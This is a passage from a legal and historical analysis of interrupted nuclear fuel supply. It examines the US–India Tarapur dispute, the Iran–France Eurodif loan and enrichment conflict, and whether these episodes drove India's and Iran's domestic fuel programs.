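Many American critics thought India had broken the bargain well before the United States withheld anything. Whether they were right depends on which bargain they meant, because the plutonium for India's nuclear test did not come from Tarapur.

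The plutonium came from CIRUS, the research reactor supplied by Canada. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, both in its agreement with Canada and in a 1956 heavy-water contract with the United States. Indian officials claimed that the device was entirely Indian. According to Milhollin, the State Department wrote in July 1976 that India had mixed American heavy water with its own. The department acknowledged that CIRUS had started up with only American water and that some of it must have been present when the reactor made the plutonium, but maintained that nobody could establish the plutonium's origin "conclusively".

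That was a weak defense, because the link between American material and the test is strong. Milhollin estimated that a reactor like CIRUS loses about 0.3% of its heavy water a year. At that rate, CIRUS would have lost only a few percent of its original supply by 1974, unless India had deliberately removed the American water.

Whether India violated the 1956 contract is less certain, because India called the explosion peaceful. The 1970 American note opposing explosive use could not add a duty to an existing contract, but after receiving it India could not claim to be unaware of how the United States interpreted the contract.

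The evidence on Tarapur's own fuel supports India. At the U.S. Senate hearing in June 1980, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher testified that the fuel was under safeguards, that India had not reprocessed it, and that, as far as the government knew, India had met all its other obligations under the 1963 agreement. After the test, the United States had also obtained an explicit Indian commitment to use the fuel only for the power station's needs. This mattered because the agreement itself prohibited atomic weapons and "any other military purpose", so India could argue that a peaceful explosion was allowed.

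People who confused the two supplies, as the League of Conservation Voters did, could easily conclude that India had forfeited its claim to Tarapur fuel. An American shipment arrived after the Senate vote of September 1980, but *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), an Indian commentary, puts the end of American supply in the mid-1970s and describes Tarapur as "left high and dry".

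The rule on material breach would not have entitled the United States to end a separate agreement even if India had breached the heavy-water contract. Desai drew much the same distinction in 1978, when he conceded that the fuel difficulties arose from the explosion but said the agreement "did not warrant any break of it". A breach of the heavy-water contract might still have justified a countermeasure, in which a state withholds something it owes to make another state correct an earlier wrong. The state normally has to demand a remedy first, and its response must be proportionate. The United States did not present its refusal of fuel as a countermeasure. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained at the 1980 hearing that it had not even protested at India's use of American heavy water.

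### Why neither government declared a breach

By 1980 India held about 200 tons of used and unused American-supplied fuel. In his opinion attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order, Gilinsky wrote that India could separate more than a ton of plutonium from this fuel. India said it would be free to reprocess the fuel if the supply stopped, and Gilinsky described the stock as a hostage.

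Rao told the Lok Sabha that the used fuel "belongs to us", and the agreement confirmed that India owned it. But India could reprocess the fuel in its own plants only after the two governments had jointly determined that safeguards could work there. India argued that this condition no longer applied, because the IAEA had taken over the inspections in 1971 and had agreed in 1980 to inspect India's reprocessing plant.

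Milhollin disagreed, noting that measurement errors at such a plant ranged from 1% in theory to as much as 10% in practice. For the roughly 1,300 kg of plutonium in Tarapur's fuel, that meant 13 to 130 kg could disappear undetected. He also cited estimates that plutonium oxide could be turned into a bomb within one to three weeks, while the agency's formal reporting of a loss might take six months. These were good reasons for the United States to withhold its consent, though India could point to the agency's willingness to inspect the plant.

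An American breach also probably would not have released India from every duty. Article VI recorded that India accepted safeguards on the reactor equipment "in consideration of the fact" that Tarapur would run only on American fuel, so India could fairly argue that those safeguards depended on continued supply. Its case was weaker for fuel already delivered, because ending a treaty does not normally cancel obligations that earlier performance has created. The 1971 agreement also involved the IAEA, and the IAEA's text of its preamble repeated the peaceful-use requirement.

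American officials did not want to test any of this. One reason Carter gave Congress for shipping fuel in 1980 was to avoid a claim of breach, and Christopher warned that India might also disregard the American veto on sending the material to other countries. Rowen, who opposed the shipments, proposed taking the used fuel back, perhaps in exchange for cancelling part of India's debt on the reactors. Milhollin later pointed out that removing it would take many years because there were too few shipping casks and the railroad from Tarapur to Bombay had limited capacity.

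India had its own reasons to avoid declaring a breach. Milhollin thought its threat was probably a bluff, because its legal position was weak and other suppliers would have demanded stricter controls. Either way, the threat was useful only while the Americans still had something to lose. Declaring a breach would have ended India's claim to future fuel and started a dispute over the used fuel that no court could settle. Rao said in 1982 that parts of the agreement benefited India and that it wanted to keep them until 1993 if it could.

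This explains why Indian ministers chose their words so carefully. Desai told the Lok Sabha in 1978 that there was "no breach of agreement yet", because the Americans had not refused and the supply was "only delayed". He added that if they said they could not supply the fuel, India could buy it elsewhere and reprocess the used fuel. In April 1981 Rao said that some delays were so long that they "almost amount to default". He also said that "the violation is taking place" on the American side. Yet in the same debate he denied that the United States had unilaterally abrogated the agreement, and one member, Subramaniam Swamy, interjected that it was "unilateral with your permission".

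The Americans were just as careful. When India asked for assurances of timely supply, they formally replied that the agreement made such assurances unnecessary, but informally indicated that US law would make further supplies difficult.

### Delay, then repudiation

The vocabulary of interrupted supply fits the Tarapur case best if each stage has its own grade.

| Stage | Grade |
|---|---|
| Late shipments between 1975 and 1980 | Delay, with a possible claim of breach where the United States missed agreed dates |
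| The NNPA's new export conditions | Change in the supplier's law |
| The American statement of April 1981 that India could not expect more fuel | Probably repudiation |
| The end of the agreement in October 1993 | Lapse |

Most importantly, the United States told India in April 1981, twelve years before the agreement expired, that it would not perform the main part of its promise, and it gave only its own law as the reason. Under the ordinary rules of treaty law, that was more than a delay. India did not treat the statement as ending the agreement, so the agreement remained in force until France took over deliveries.

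Lawyers could also disagree about whether the French arrangement amended the 1963 agreement. The United Nations Treaty Series entry *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* describes the exchange of notes of 30 November 1982 as an amendment, but Milhollin quotes the State Department as saying it was not. In his view, the United States had only delegated its duty to France and would have been responsible to India if French deliveries stopped. Either way, India had accepted a substitute supplier, so it is hard to claim that the United States was still in breach once French fuel arrived.

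An American lawyer could also dispute that the American conduct amounted to repudiation. Rao himself said that an amicable termination was only one of several options under discussion. The promise was to supply fuel "as needed", and Rowen argued that any American obligation was only to keep the reactors running, which the fuel in India could do for several years. India could answer that the two governments had agreed on a delivery schedule in September 1976, and that refusing all future fuel was different from delivering a shipment late.

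In another defense of the United States, Milhollin argued that it was entitled to suspend supply because India's view that safeguards and peaceful-use promises would end in 1993 was a repudiation. However, the agreement did not address the point, and Washington had not given this as its reason for stopping supply.

A different verdict would most likely come from how one reads the 1966 contract's clause about American law. Under a broad reading, the United States may have been within its rights throughout, while under a narrow one it had no good legal excuse for refusing to supply the fuel.

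## What did Iran buy in Eurodif, and who withdrew first?

In Eurodif, the buyer, Iran, withdrew first, whereas India still wanted its fuel when the United States stopped supplying Tarapur. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its purchases in June 1979, nineteen months before the first delivery was due, and France's documented refusal to supply Iran came twelve years later. For most of the time in between, the two countries argued about money rather than uranium.

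### A tenth of the plant

Eurodif enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter uranium-235 pass slightly more easily. France had mastered the process at its Pierrelatte plant, and in 1969 President Georges Pompidou invited other European countries to help build a much larger plant. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the early studies but then left to develop centrifuges at Urenco. Sweden withdrew soon after the partners founded Eurodif in late 1973, and Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake.

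Iran did not hold its shares directly. It owned 40% of Sofidif, a company it set up with France, and Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran's interest was therefore:

40% × 25% = 10%

France owned the other 60% of Sofidif, which gave it another 15% of Eurodif. By 1980 it also held 36.53% directly, which brought its total to a 51.53% majority.

Each partner could take a share of the output equal to its share of the capital, Senator Genton explained to the French parliament in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980). At full capacity the plant would produce 10.8 million separative work units a year, so Iran's tenth came to 1.08 million. In the Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst met betrekking tot EURODIF* (1980), a bill to approve a treaty on the company, ministers estimated that the plant could turn 16,900 tonnes of natural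 uranium a year into 2,840 tonnes enriched to 3%. A tenth of that is 284 tonnes, enough for about ten 1,000-megawatt reactors.

Iran still had to pay for this uranium. Customers delivered natural uranium to Eurodif and paid to have it enriched. Iran was supposed to send its first natural uranium in June 1980 and receive its first enriched uranium in January 1981.

Partners were also obliged to buy their share of the output. Eurodif had sold nearly all its production up to 1990 in advance, about 90% of it to companies in the shareholders' own countries, and expected to repay almost all its debts by then from these sales. If a partner stopped buying, Eurodif would lose income it was counting on.

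For a while Iran planned to buy even more. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 American report on Coredif, a second company that the same partners founded in 1975 to study another plant of this type. Iran held 20% of Coredif directly and Eurodif held 51%. Because Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif, its total interest in Coredif was about 25%.

### A loan on separate terms

Iran's largest payment was a loan. France and Iran signed a broad cooperation agreement in 1974. The loan agreements followed on 23 February 1975, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation. Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), and the French state guaranteed repayment. Many accounts date the loan to 1974, probably because the cooperation agreement was signed that year.

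Iran's $1 billion loan was worth a little over four billion francs at the exchange rates of the time. Belgian ministers put the money needed to build and start the plant at about 23 billion francs up to the end of 1981, so Iran lent almost a fifth of it. Its tenth of Eurodif's share capital came to only 100 million francs.

Iran paid another $180 million in 1977. Some later writers call this a second loan for construction, but Arms Control Today calls it a payment for future enrichment. The second description is more likely, because France later argued that Iran owed more than the $180 million for the enrichment it had ordered, and because Eurodif financed the plant partly with customer deposits. The distinction matters because a borrower has to repay a loan, while a seller may try to keep a deposit if the customer cancels.

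The $1 billion was a loan, which the CEA had to repay even if Iran cancelled its enrichment orders. If Iran did cancel, it might owe damages to Eurodif and Sofidif, which were separate companies. After 1979 each side could therefore claim, with some justification, that the other owed it money.

### A French plant under French law

The partners had argued hard over where to put the plant. Genton wrote that the Belgian and Italian sites were economically and technically at least as good as the French one, and that Italy proposed larger tax concessions. France won the plant through the influence of the CEA, which promoted the project and owned the process.

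Genton wrote that the benefits of a French site included the large share of construction spending that went to French companies and better protection for the secret design of the diffusion barriers. He added that building in France removed the political risks of a foreign site for an essential stage of the country's fuel supply. The other partners took on those risks instead.

The partners had seats on Eurodif's supervisory board, but this did not give Iran the technology, which France kept to itself, or exempt Iran from French law when it wanted to take its uranium home.

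France, Belgium and Spain signed a treaty on Eurodif on 20 March 1980, more than six years after the company was founded. It would have done little for Iran. The treaty dealt with tax, loan guarantees and safeguards, and it let public shareholders from member countries take their dividends and loan repayments home, but none of its articles guaranteed delivery of enriched uranium. Iran had not signed, and Genton thought Iran would join only if it kept its stake.

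### Iran cancels

The Shah fell in early 1979, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, at first had no interest in nuclear power. According to the Court of Cassation, Iran then stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed, and suspended both the advances it owed as a shareholder and its payments as a customer. Several months later, in June 1979, Iran gave notice that it was abandoning its nuclear program and would stop acquiring enriched uranium.

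Eurodif had not missed any deliveries to Iran by then. The plant had begun supplying the French electricity company EDF on 9 April 1979, but Iran's first delivery was not due for another year and a half.

Iran's plans for its shares are less clear. In October 1980 Genton reported that Iran had stopped meeting its financial obligations as a shareholder and had made contradictory statements about keeping its stake. Two months later, Belgian ministers wrote that Iran had announced it would meet those obligations and wanted to be released only from its purchases. Iran may have changed its position, or its announcements may not have matched its payments. In both accounts, it no longer wanted the enrichment.

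Italy's share of the output was also far larger than it needed, so it negotiated a cut in its holding from 25% to 16.25%, and France's direct holding grew by about the same amount. Italy's purchases fell along with its shares. If the Belgian account is right, Iran, by contrast, wanted to drop the purchases but keep the shares, and it had stopped paying before there was any agreement.

A state normally remains bound by its contracts after a change of government, even a revolution, so Iran repudiated its contract by giving notice and leaving its bills unpaid. This may have been sensible for a government that no longer planned to build reactors, but it left Eurodif with a plant sized partly for Iranian orders.

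### The courts freeze the loan

As their contracts provided, Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris against Iran, which owned 40% of Sofidif. They wanted the arbitrators to find Iran in default and decide how much it owed.

Eurodif put its loss at nearly nine billion francs, apparently over the years 1981 to 1990, or about 830 francs for each unit of enrichment in Iran's full share over ten years. European enrichers charged roughly 500 francs a unit in 1979, judging by a comparison with American prices that Voigt, the US uranium chief, gave that year. Even allowing for a decade of inflation, Eurodif seems to have claimed close to the full price of Iran's orders. Iran could have answered that the company might sell some of that capacity to others or produce less. Belgian ministers reported studies showing that the plant could run below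 capacity without becoming unprofitable.

The companies also asked a Paris commercial court for a conservatory attachment, an order that freezes a debtor's property, including money that third parties owe the debtor, until someone decides whether the debt exists. Eurodif and Sofidif claimed that Iran owed them compensation, and the CEA owed Iran the loan. The order therefore required the CEA and the French state to hold the loan money until the claim was decided.

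The companies obtained the order in October 1979. The court provisionally set the amount at nine billion francs, about the size of Eurodif's claim and roughly twice the loan's principal at that year's exchange rate. Iran appealed, and the case went through the French courts for nearly ten years.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Commercial court, Paris | Froze the debt to Iran |
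| 21 April 1982 | Court of Appeal, Paris | Lifted the freeze |
| 14 March 1984 | Court of Cassation | Quashed the 1982 ruling and sent the case to Versailles |
| 9 July 1986 | Court of Appeal, Versailles | Upheld the freeze |
| 20 March 1989 | Court of Cassation | Dismissed Iran's appeals |

Iran relied on state immunity. Under French law a foreign state's property is normally immune from seizure, even when the state has lost a case or may lose one. The courts made an exception for property the state had committed to a commercial activity, if the claim arose from the same activity. They disagreed about how to apply the exception to a loan.

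The Paris appeal judges reasoned that the money, once repaid, would return to the Iranian treasury with no particular purpose, so it was public money and immune. The Court of Cassation looked instead at where the debt came from. Iran had lent the money to pay for the enrichment program, and the companies' claim concerned that same program. The Versailles court then found that the program was a commercial activity under private law, so Iran could not claim immunity.

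Iran further argued in its last appeal that a French court could not order an attachment during arbitration, because doing so meant judging the dispute itself. The Court of Cassation answered that the lower court had only needed to find that a debt appeared to exist. Iran also pointed out that the loan contract did not reserve the money for a commercial purpose. The court held that judges could establish the purpose from other evidence, including related agreements that the two states had not signed.

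*Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, a published report of the 1982 case, also lists the question of whether Iran waived its immunity by accepting ICC arbitration. The 1989 ruling did not depend on that question.

These rulings established that the companies could freeze the money, but left the arbitrators to decide how much Iran owed for cancelling.

### France repays in installments

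The two governments negotiated over the loan while the case continued. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that French and Iranian officials initialed a repayment agreement in late October 1986, and that Iran sought interest as well as the original $1 billion. France paid $330 million that November. According to Iran's news agency, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), an Iranian deputy minister said the two countries had resolved only part of their financial disputes.

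The agreement also sent the loan dispute to international arbitration. Iran's parliament ratified that step on 17 May 1987, according to *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, a report in the energy industry newsletter MEES. In December, a French spokesman strongly hinted at a second installment, according to MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987).

The Los Angeles Times (1988) described a payment the following year as the final one, but this cannot be right. MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989) put the total repaid by September 1989 at $630 million, and the two governments had just agreed to monthly talks about the rest. In November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Mahmoud Vaezi, expressed optimism about a settlement, according to MEES's *Optimism Expressed on Settlement of Iran's Eurodif Loan* (1989).

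It is unclear how France made these payments while the freeze was in force. The Versailles court had upheld the freeze in July 1986, four months before the first installment. The French state controlled both companies, so they may have agreed to release part of the money.

French officials said they hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. Unnamed sources in the Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* alleged that the settlement was part of a deal for the hostages' release, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Asks France for $1 Billion, but Not for Hostages* a French ambassador denied any connection. Some writers allege that the dispute motivated bombings in Paris and the 1986 murder of Georges Besse, Eurodif's first chairman. Others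 doubt this, and the French militant group Action Directe claimed responsibility for the murder.

### Did Iran demand uranium in the early 1980s?

Some encyclopedia accounts say that Iran demanded its 10% of the output in 1981 and that France refused. If so, Iran changed its mind almost immediately, and France had withheld fuel for a decade by 1991.

In December 1980, Belgian ministers described Iran as asking to be released from its purchases, which casts doubt on the date even though Iran's first delivery was due the next month. The facts that the Court of Cassation set out in 1989 include no later request for uranium. Press reports from 1986 describe Iran as wanting its loan back with interest, and Arms Control Today places the change in Iran's position around 1991.

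An Iranian official could still have asked for uranium in 1981. But that would have contradicted what Iran had been seeking a few weeks earlier, and the claim needs better evidence than a statement in an encyclopedia. The story may have come from the delivery date in the original contract.

Iran's interest probably revived before 1991. Reza Amrollahi, the head of its atomic energy organization, reportedly visited the plant in December 1986 and proposed resuming nuclear cooperation, but the two sides signed nothing. Proposing to resume cooperation is also different from demanding fuel under the old contract.

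### The request of 1991

In July 1991 Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, came to Paris to complete the settlement, which was to cover the rest of the loan and the compensation that French companies claimed for cancelled contracts. The day before the planned signing, he said that only "technical problems" remained.

The signing did not take place. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites reports in the French newspapers *Le Monde* and *Les Echos* that Velayati asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and France rejected the request. The French Foreign Ministry declined to comment. Its spokesman had already said that "a grain of sand" was holding up the agreement, without explaining what it was.

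The newspapers gave political reasons for the refusal. Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian need for the uranium. France had just announced that it would join the NPT, which made this an awkward time for such a sale.

Iran could answer that it was already a member of the NPT and that Eurodif's uranium was suitable for power reactors. The 1980 treaty on Eurodif let the partners send material to a country without nuclear weapons if it accepted safeguards, so it did not necessarily forbid a sale to Iran. But it did not require France to sell, and Iran would have had to store the uranium until it had a reactor.

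France's legal argument was that the contract had expired in 1990. The other evidence fits that date. Eurodif had apparently calculated its losses from Iran's cancellation up to 1990, and the contracts for nearly all of its output covered the same period. Eurodif had also sought damages for Iran's refusal to buy enrichment in those years. If Iran paid those damages, it could not easily claim that Eurodif still had to deliver under the same contract.

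Iran had a better argument from its shares. The Court of Cassation described Iran's right to a tenth of the output as corresponding to its tenth of the capital, and Iran still held that interest in 1991. If that right outlasted the purchase contract, Iran could have asked for a new contract on the same terms as the other partners. Whether this argument was sound depends on the wording of the shareholder agreements, and no court ruled on it.

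### What the settlement changed

The two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest, according to Arms Control Today. If that total includes the $630 million France had repaid by 1989, about $970 million remained to be paid. The French companies received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance company. Iran kept its stake in Sofidif.

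Meanwhile, separate arbitrations over French reactors had produced awards both for and against Iran. MEES's *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991) reported an award of 550 million francs against Framatome, the French reactor builder, about half of it for money Iran had advanced in the 1970s. In October, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other companies 4.06 billion francs ($716 million), according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991). This award compensated them for a power station that Iran had cancelled after the revolution. It did not concern Eurodif, but it suggests Iran would have had difficulty defending its other cancellations of 1979.

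Parts of the settlement reportedly remain secret. Some accounts say it restored Iran's right to take 10% of the output for civilian use, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to technology and "no right to take enriched uranium". Although the ministry had an interest in saying so during a dispute over Iran's nuclear program, it was describing an agreement that France had signed, so its account deserves more weight than an unsourced summary.

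The 2007 statement bears on who was right in 1991, because in it the ministry described the 1991 agreements as amending the 1974 cooperation agreement. If Iran's only right to uranium had expired in 1990, the negotiators would have had little need to remove it a year later. They may simply have wanted to prevent another argument, or they may have thought that Iran's shares still gave it some claim.

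### The stake after 1991

Iran was now an investor in an enrichment plant it could not buy from. Sofidif attended Eurodif's supervisory board meetings, received its share of the dividends and passed it on to its own shareholders.

Iran kept its Sofidif shares, but the dividends stopped reaching it after December 2006, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737. The resolution froze the funds of several Iranian bodies, including the atomic energy organization that held the shares. A French decree of 8 February 2007 required the economy minister's permission for any payment to them. In April the Foreign Ministry confirmed that France was refusing permission for the Sofidif dividend.

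The plant was also nearing the end of its life. Areva, its French owner, had agreed with EDF to run it at the minimum technical level until the end of 2012, while a centrifuge plant on the same site took over (Dalton, 2010, *Agreement Reached On Eurodif Uranium Enrichment Plant*). Enrichment stopped sooner, in June 2012.

Sofidif outlived the plant for at least a while. An opinion piece republished in November 2013 by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, said that Sofidif still had a Paris office and an auditor, and that Iran had appointed a new permanent representative to it in September 2012. It is unclear whether the company still exists or whether Iran ever received the blocked dividends.

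### How far was it a broken promise?

In 1979 Iran broke its agreement to buy enrichment from Eurodif. It stopped paying and cancelled before Eurodif owed it any fuel. Iran included Eurodif in its 2010 list of grievances against foreign suppliers, but Eurodif failed to deliver in the early 1980s because Iran had cancelled.

Iran had a reasonable complaint about the repayment of its loan in the 1980s. The French state had guaranteed the loan, but companies it controlled persuaded French courts to freeze the repayment. This was lawful, and an unpaid seller would normally seek some security. But the Paris appeal court lifted the freeze in April 1982, and the Court of Cassation did not overturn that decision until March 1984. The first reported installment came only in November 1986. Unless the loan was not yet due, Iran could fairly ask why France had paid nothing between the two rulings.

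France clearly turned down an Iranian request for uranium only once, in 1991. The refusal probably did not break the purchase contract, which Iran had repudiated and which had apparently expired. But it may have denied Iran a right that came with its shares, and a court that read the shareholder agreements that way could have ruled for Iran. Iran did not pursue the claim, and according to the French account of the settlement, it gave up any right to the uranium when it signed.

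## Did these episodes cause the distrust, or did India and Iran already want their own fuel?

Indian and Iranian officials have both cited withheld fuel as a reason to make their own. If that was the cause, the work should have begun, or at least sped up, after a supplier failed to deliver. India had started its work long before that happened. Iran began its secret enrichment program a few years after the United States and Germany withheld fuel, but six years before France refused to deliver uranium from Eurodif.

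### India's plans were older than Tarapur

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear program, proposed a three-stage plan in 1954. India would run its first reactors on natural uranium, separate plutonium from the used fuel for a second generation, and eventually use thorium, which it has in abundance. The plan required reprocessing but no enrichment, so no foreign supplier of enriched uranium could block it.

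Tarapur was an exception. India bought it because General Electric could build it quickly and the US government lent much of the money at low interest. In December 1963, four months after signing the Tarapur agreement, India arranged with Canada to build a natural-uranium reactor in Rajasthan. Most of India's later power reactors followed that design.

| Date | Interruption | Step towards domestic fuel |
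|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | Bhabha proposes the three-stage plan |
| 1963 | – | India chooses a natural-uranium reactor for Rajasthan |
| 1964–65 | – | India starts separating plutonium at Trombay, near Bombay |
| 1974 | Canada ends nuclear cooperation after India's test | – |
| 1975–80 | American shipments for Tarapur arrive late | India works on plutonium-based fuel for Tarapur |
| 1981 | The United States tells India to expect no more fuel | – |
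| 1986 | – | India announces that it has enriched uranium in a pilot plant |
| About 1990 | – | The Rattehalli enrichment plant starts up |
| October 1993 | France stops supplying Tarapur | – |
| 1994 | – | The first plutonium-based assemblies go into Tarapur |

India still depended on foreign suppliers at first, even with reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Rajasthan reactors needed heavy water and used Canadian designs and parts. When Canada withdrew, India had to finish the second reactor largely by itself and find heavy water elsewhere. Canada's withdrawal probably did more than the trouble at Tarapur to make Indian industry self-sufficient, because it affected the kind of reactor India planned to build many of. But India was already pursuing self-sufficiency when Canada withdrew.

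The American cutoff had a clearer effect on Tarapur's own fuel. Plutonium oxide blended with uranium oxide can replace some of the uranium-235 in a light-water reactor, and Tarapur's used fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium. The 1963 agreement already set conditions for reprocessing, so India had intended to do it from the start. But Bhabha had meant the plutonium for a different kind of reactor, and using it at Tarapur made most sense if enriched uranium might not arrive. India loaded only a few assemblies of the blended fuel in the 1990s, enough to test the method but far too few to replace imports.

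The enrichment plant at Rattehalli, near Mysore, was much too small to replace the Tarapur fuel India lost in the cutoff. Each of India's two 1980 applications covered about a year's fuel, 19,859 kg. Producing that much uranium at an average enrichment of 2.5% takes roughly 56,000 separative work units, if the leftover uranium contains 0.25% uranium-235. Outside estimates put Rattehalli's capacity in the 1990s at a few thousand units a year, and India went on buying Tarapur's fuel abroad. Most analysts think India built the plant mainly to fuel submarine reactors, which need more highly enriched uranium.

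The American cutoff therefore gave Indian officials a good argument for a policy they already had. It may also have made enrichment research easier to fund, but India had other reasons to continue that research, including the need for submarine fuel.

### Iran's four complaints

In a March 2010 note, Iran listed four cases that it called root causes of its lack of confidence in Western fuel supply. Its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, asked the IAEA to send the note to every member. The agency numbered it INFCIRC/785, and the French text is the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010).

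The complaint against the United States concerned the Tehran Research Reactor, which the US had supplied and which makes medical isotopes. Iran wrote that an American company, AMF, had contracted to replace the reactor's fuel, which was enriched to 93%, and to double the reactor's power from 5 to 10 megawatts. The new assemblies were ready in 1980, but the US government would not let the company export them or refund more than $2 million that Iran had paid before the revolution. Iran did not mention that militants had seized the US embassy in November 1979 and were holding its staff hostage. The hostage crisis explains why the US government refused to ship weapons-grade uranium, but it is a weaker reason for blocking the refund.

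Germany had agreed to supply fuel for the power station its companies were building at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. According to Iran, the Germans had nearly finished making 70% of the fuel when they suspended work in 1980. A legal ruling later ordered Siemens, which had taken over the builder, KWU, to hand over 110 tonnes of enriched uranium and 392 tonnes of leftover depleted uranium. The German government refused to allow the transfer, and Iran sold its uranium to a European enrichment company in July 2003. Iran dated the ruling to June 1982 but also wrote that almost a decade had passed before the sale, so either the date or the interval is probably wrong. Iran also left out that KWU had abandoned Bushehr in 1979 after the new government stopped paying.

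Iran's third complaint was about 50 tonnes of natural uranium held in France. Under a 1977 contract, a French company had agreed to convert it into uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. After the revolution the French government would not release it, despite what Iran described as a ruling by a court in Lausanne. The uranium was still in France in 2010. Reactors cannot use hexafluoride as fuel, so this material would have helped Iran only if someone enriched it. By the 2000s Iran was enriching uranium itself.

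The last complaint was that Iran owned 10% of Eurodif, had lent $1 billion and had never received any enrichment. Iran did not tell the other members that it had cancelled its orders in 1979, or that France had repaid the loan with interest.

Eurodif is the best known of these cases, but it is the weakest. Iran said that in the other three, a Western government blocked the export of something Iran had already paid for or owned, and that in two of them a court or tribunal had ruled in Iran's favor. A government could reasonably conclude that paying for nuclear material abroad did not guarantee getting it.

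### What Iran did between 1980 and 1991

| Date | Interruption | Step towards domestic fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | – | The Shah's government buys into Eurodif and signs contracts for research on laser enrichment |
| 1979 | Iran cancels its Eurodif orders and stops paying for Bushehr | – |
| 1980 | The United States blocks the research reactor's fuel, and German work on Bushehr's fuel stops | – |
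| 1985 | – | Iran decides to develop centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it |
| 1987 | – | Iran obtains centrifuge drawings on the black market |
| 1991 | France refuses to supply Eurodif uranium | – |
| 2006 | – | Iran begins enriching at Natanz |
| 2009–10 | Talks on fuel for the research reactor stall | Iran starts enriching to 20% |
| 2018 | The United States leaves the 2015 nuclear deal | Iran breaks the deal's limits from 2019 and enriches to 60% from 2021 |

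Iran started its program in 1985, so the French refusal of 1991 cannot have caused it. The American and German refusals could have, since both came before the program began. But Iran was partly responsible for losing the Bushehr fuel, and it had little use for fuel in 1985 because the Bushehr plant was unfinished and Iraq, at war with Iran since 1980, was bombing it.

Iran later gave the IAEA a somewhat different explanation. An account of Iran's nuclear history published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, lists failed attempts to finish Bushehr with companies from Argentina, France, Germany and Spain, and to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. Iran said the only fuel-cycle technology it could obtain abroad was a uranium conversion process from China, so in the mid-1980s it decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. In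 this version, Iran turned to secrecy because suppliers refused to sell it technology. But they refused enrichment technology to nearly everyone, including Eurodif's other shareholders.

Iran really needed fuel only for its research reactor, and it got some. Argentina converted the reactor to fuel enriched to 20% and delivered a new supply in 1993, with the IAEA's help. The reactor uses only about 5 to 7 kg of this uranium a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Wanting to secure so little uranium does not easily explain a program to build thousands of centrifuges.

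The war with Iraq may also explain Iran's interest in enrichment. Iraq was attacking Iran with chemical weapons and had its own nuclear program. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003. That does not prove that Iran's leaders wanted a weapon in 1985, but it makes it hard to believe that they valued enrichment only as a source of reactor fuel.

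### Grievance or justification?

Many Western officials regard Iran's complaints as a justification it found after the fact. The dates partly support this view. After opponents of the government revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, Iran had to explain a program it had hidden from inspectors. In August 2005 Iran told the agency that it was restarting uranium conversion at Esfahan, a step towards enrichment (IAEA, *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission*, 2005). Russia proposed that year that Iran become part-owner of an enrichment plant in Russia, but the proposal fell through, as *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008) recounts. Arms Control Today suggested that memories of Eurodif might explain Iran's reluctance, since Russia was offering much the same arrangement.

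Bushehr makes it harder to accept that Iran enriched uranium mainly because it feared being cut off. Russia eventually finished the reactor, began delivering its fuel in 2007 and agreed to take the used fuel back. Iran's only large power reactor, where it had most to lose from a cutoff, thus depended on a foreign government, while the centrifuges at Natanz produced uranium for which Iran had no power station. Iranian officials could answer that Russia was not among the countries that had let them down, and that they could not make fuel for a Russian design without Russian help.

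Some of Iran's other behavior does fit a real fear of interruption. By 2025 it had put 45.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20% into finished fuel for the research reactor, enough for seven or eight years. The Arms Control Association suggested that past trouble in getting fuel might explain the size of this stock. Uranium in finished fuel is also harder to turn into a weapon than uranium gas, so this is what a cautious reactor operator would do. But in June 2025 Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to as much as 20%, enough to run the reactor for at least 26 years, and 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which none of its reactors used.

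Most likely, the grievance was real and Iran's leaders used it selectively. A history of refused deliveries would have strengthened the case of those in Tehran who wanted enrichment for other reasons, including a possible weapon.

### The exchange that failed in 2009

By 2009 the research reactor was running short of its Argentine fuel, and Iran asked the IAEA for help buying more. On 1 October, in Geneva, Iran provisionally agreed to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel. Iran would get back about 120 kg enriched to 20%, enough to run the reactor for roughly two decades. The exchange would also leave Iran, for a while, without enough enriched uranium at home for a bomb.

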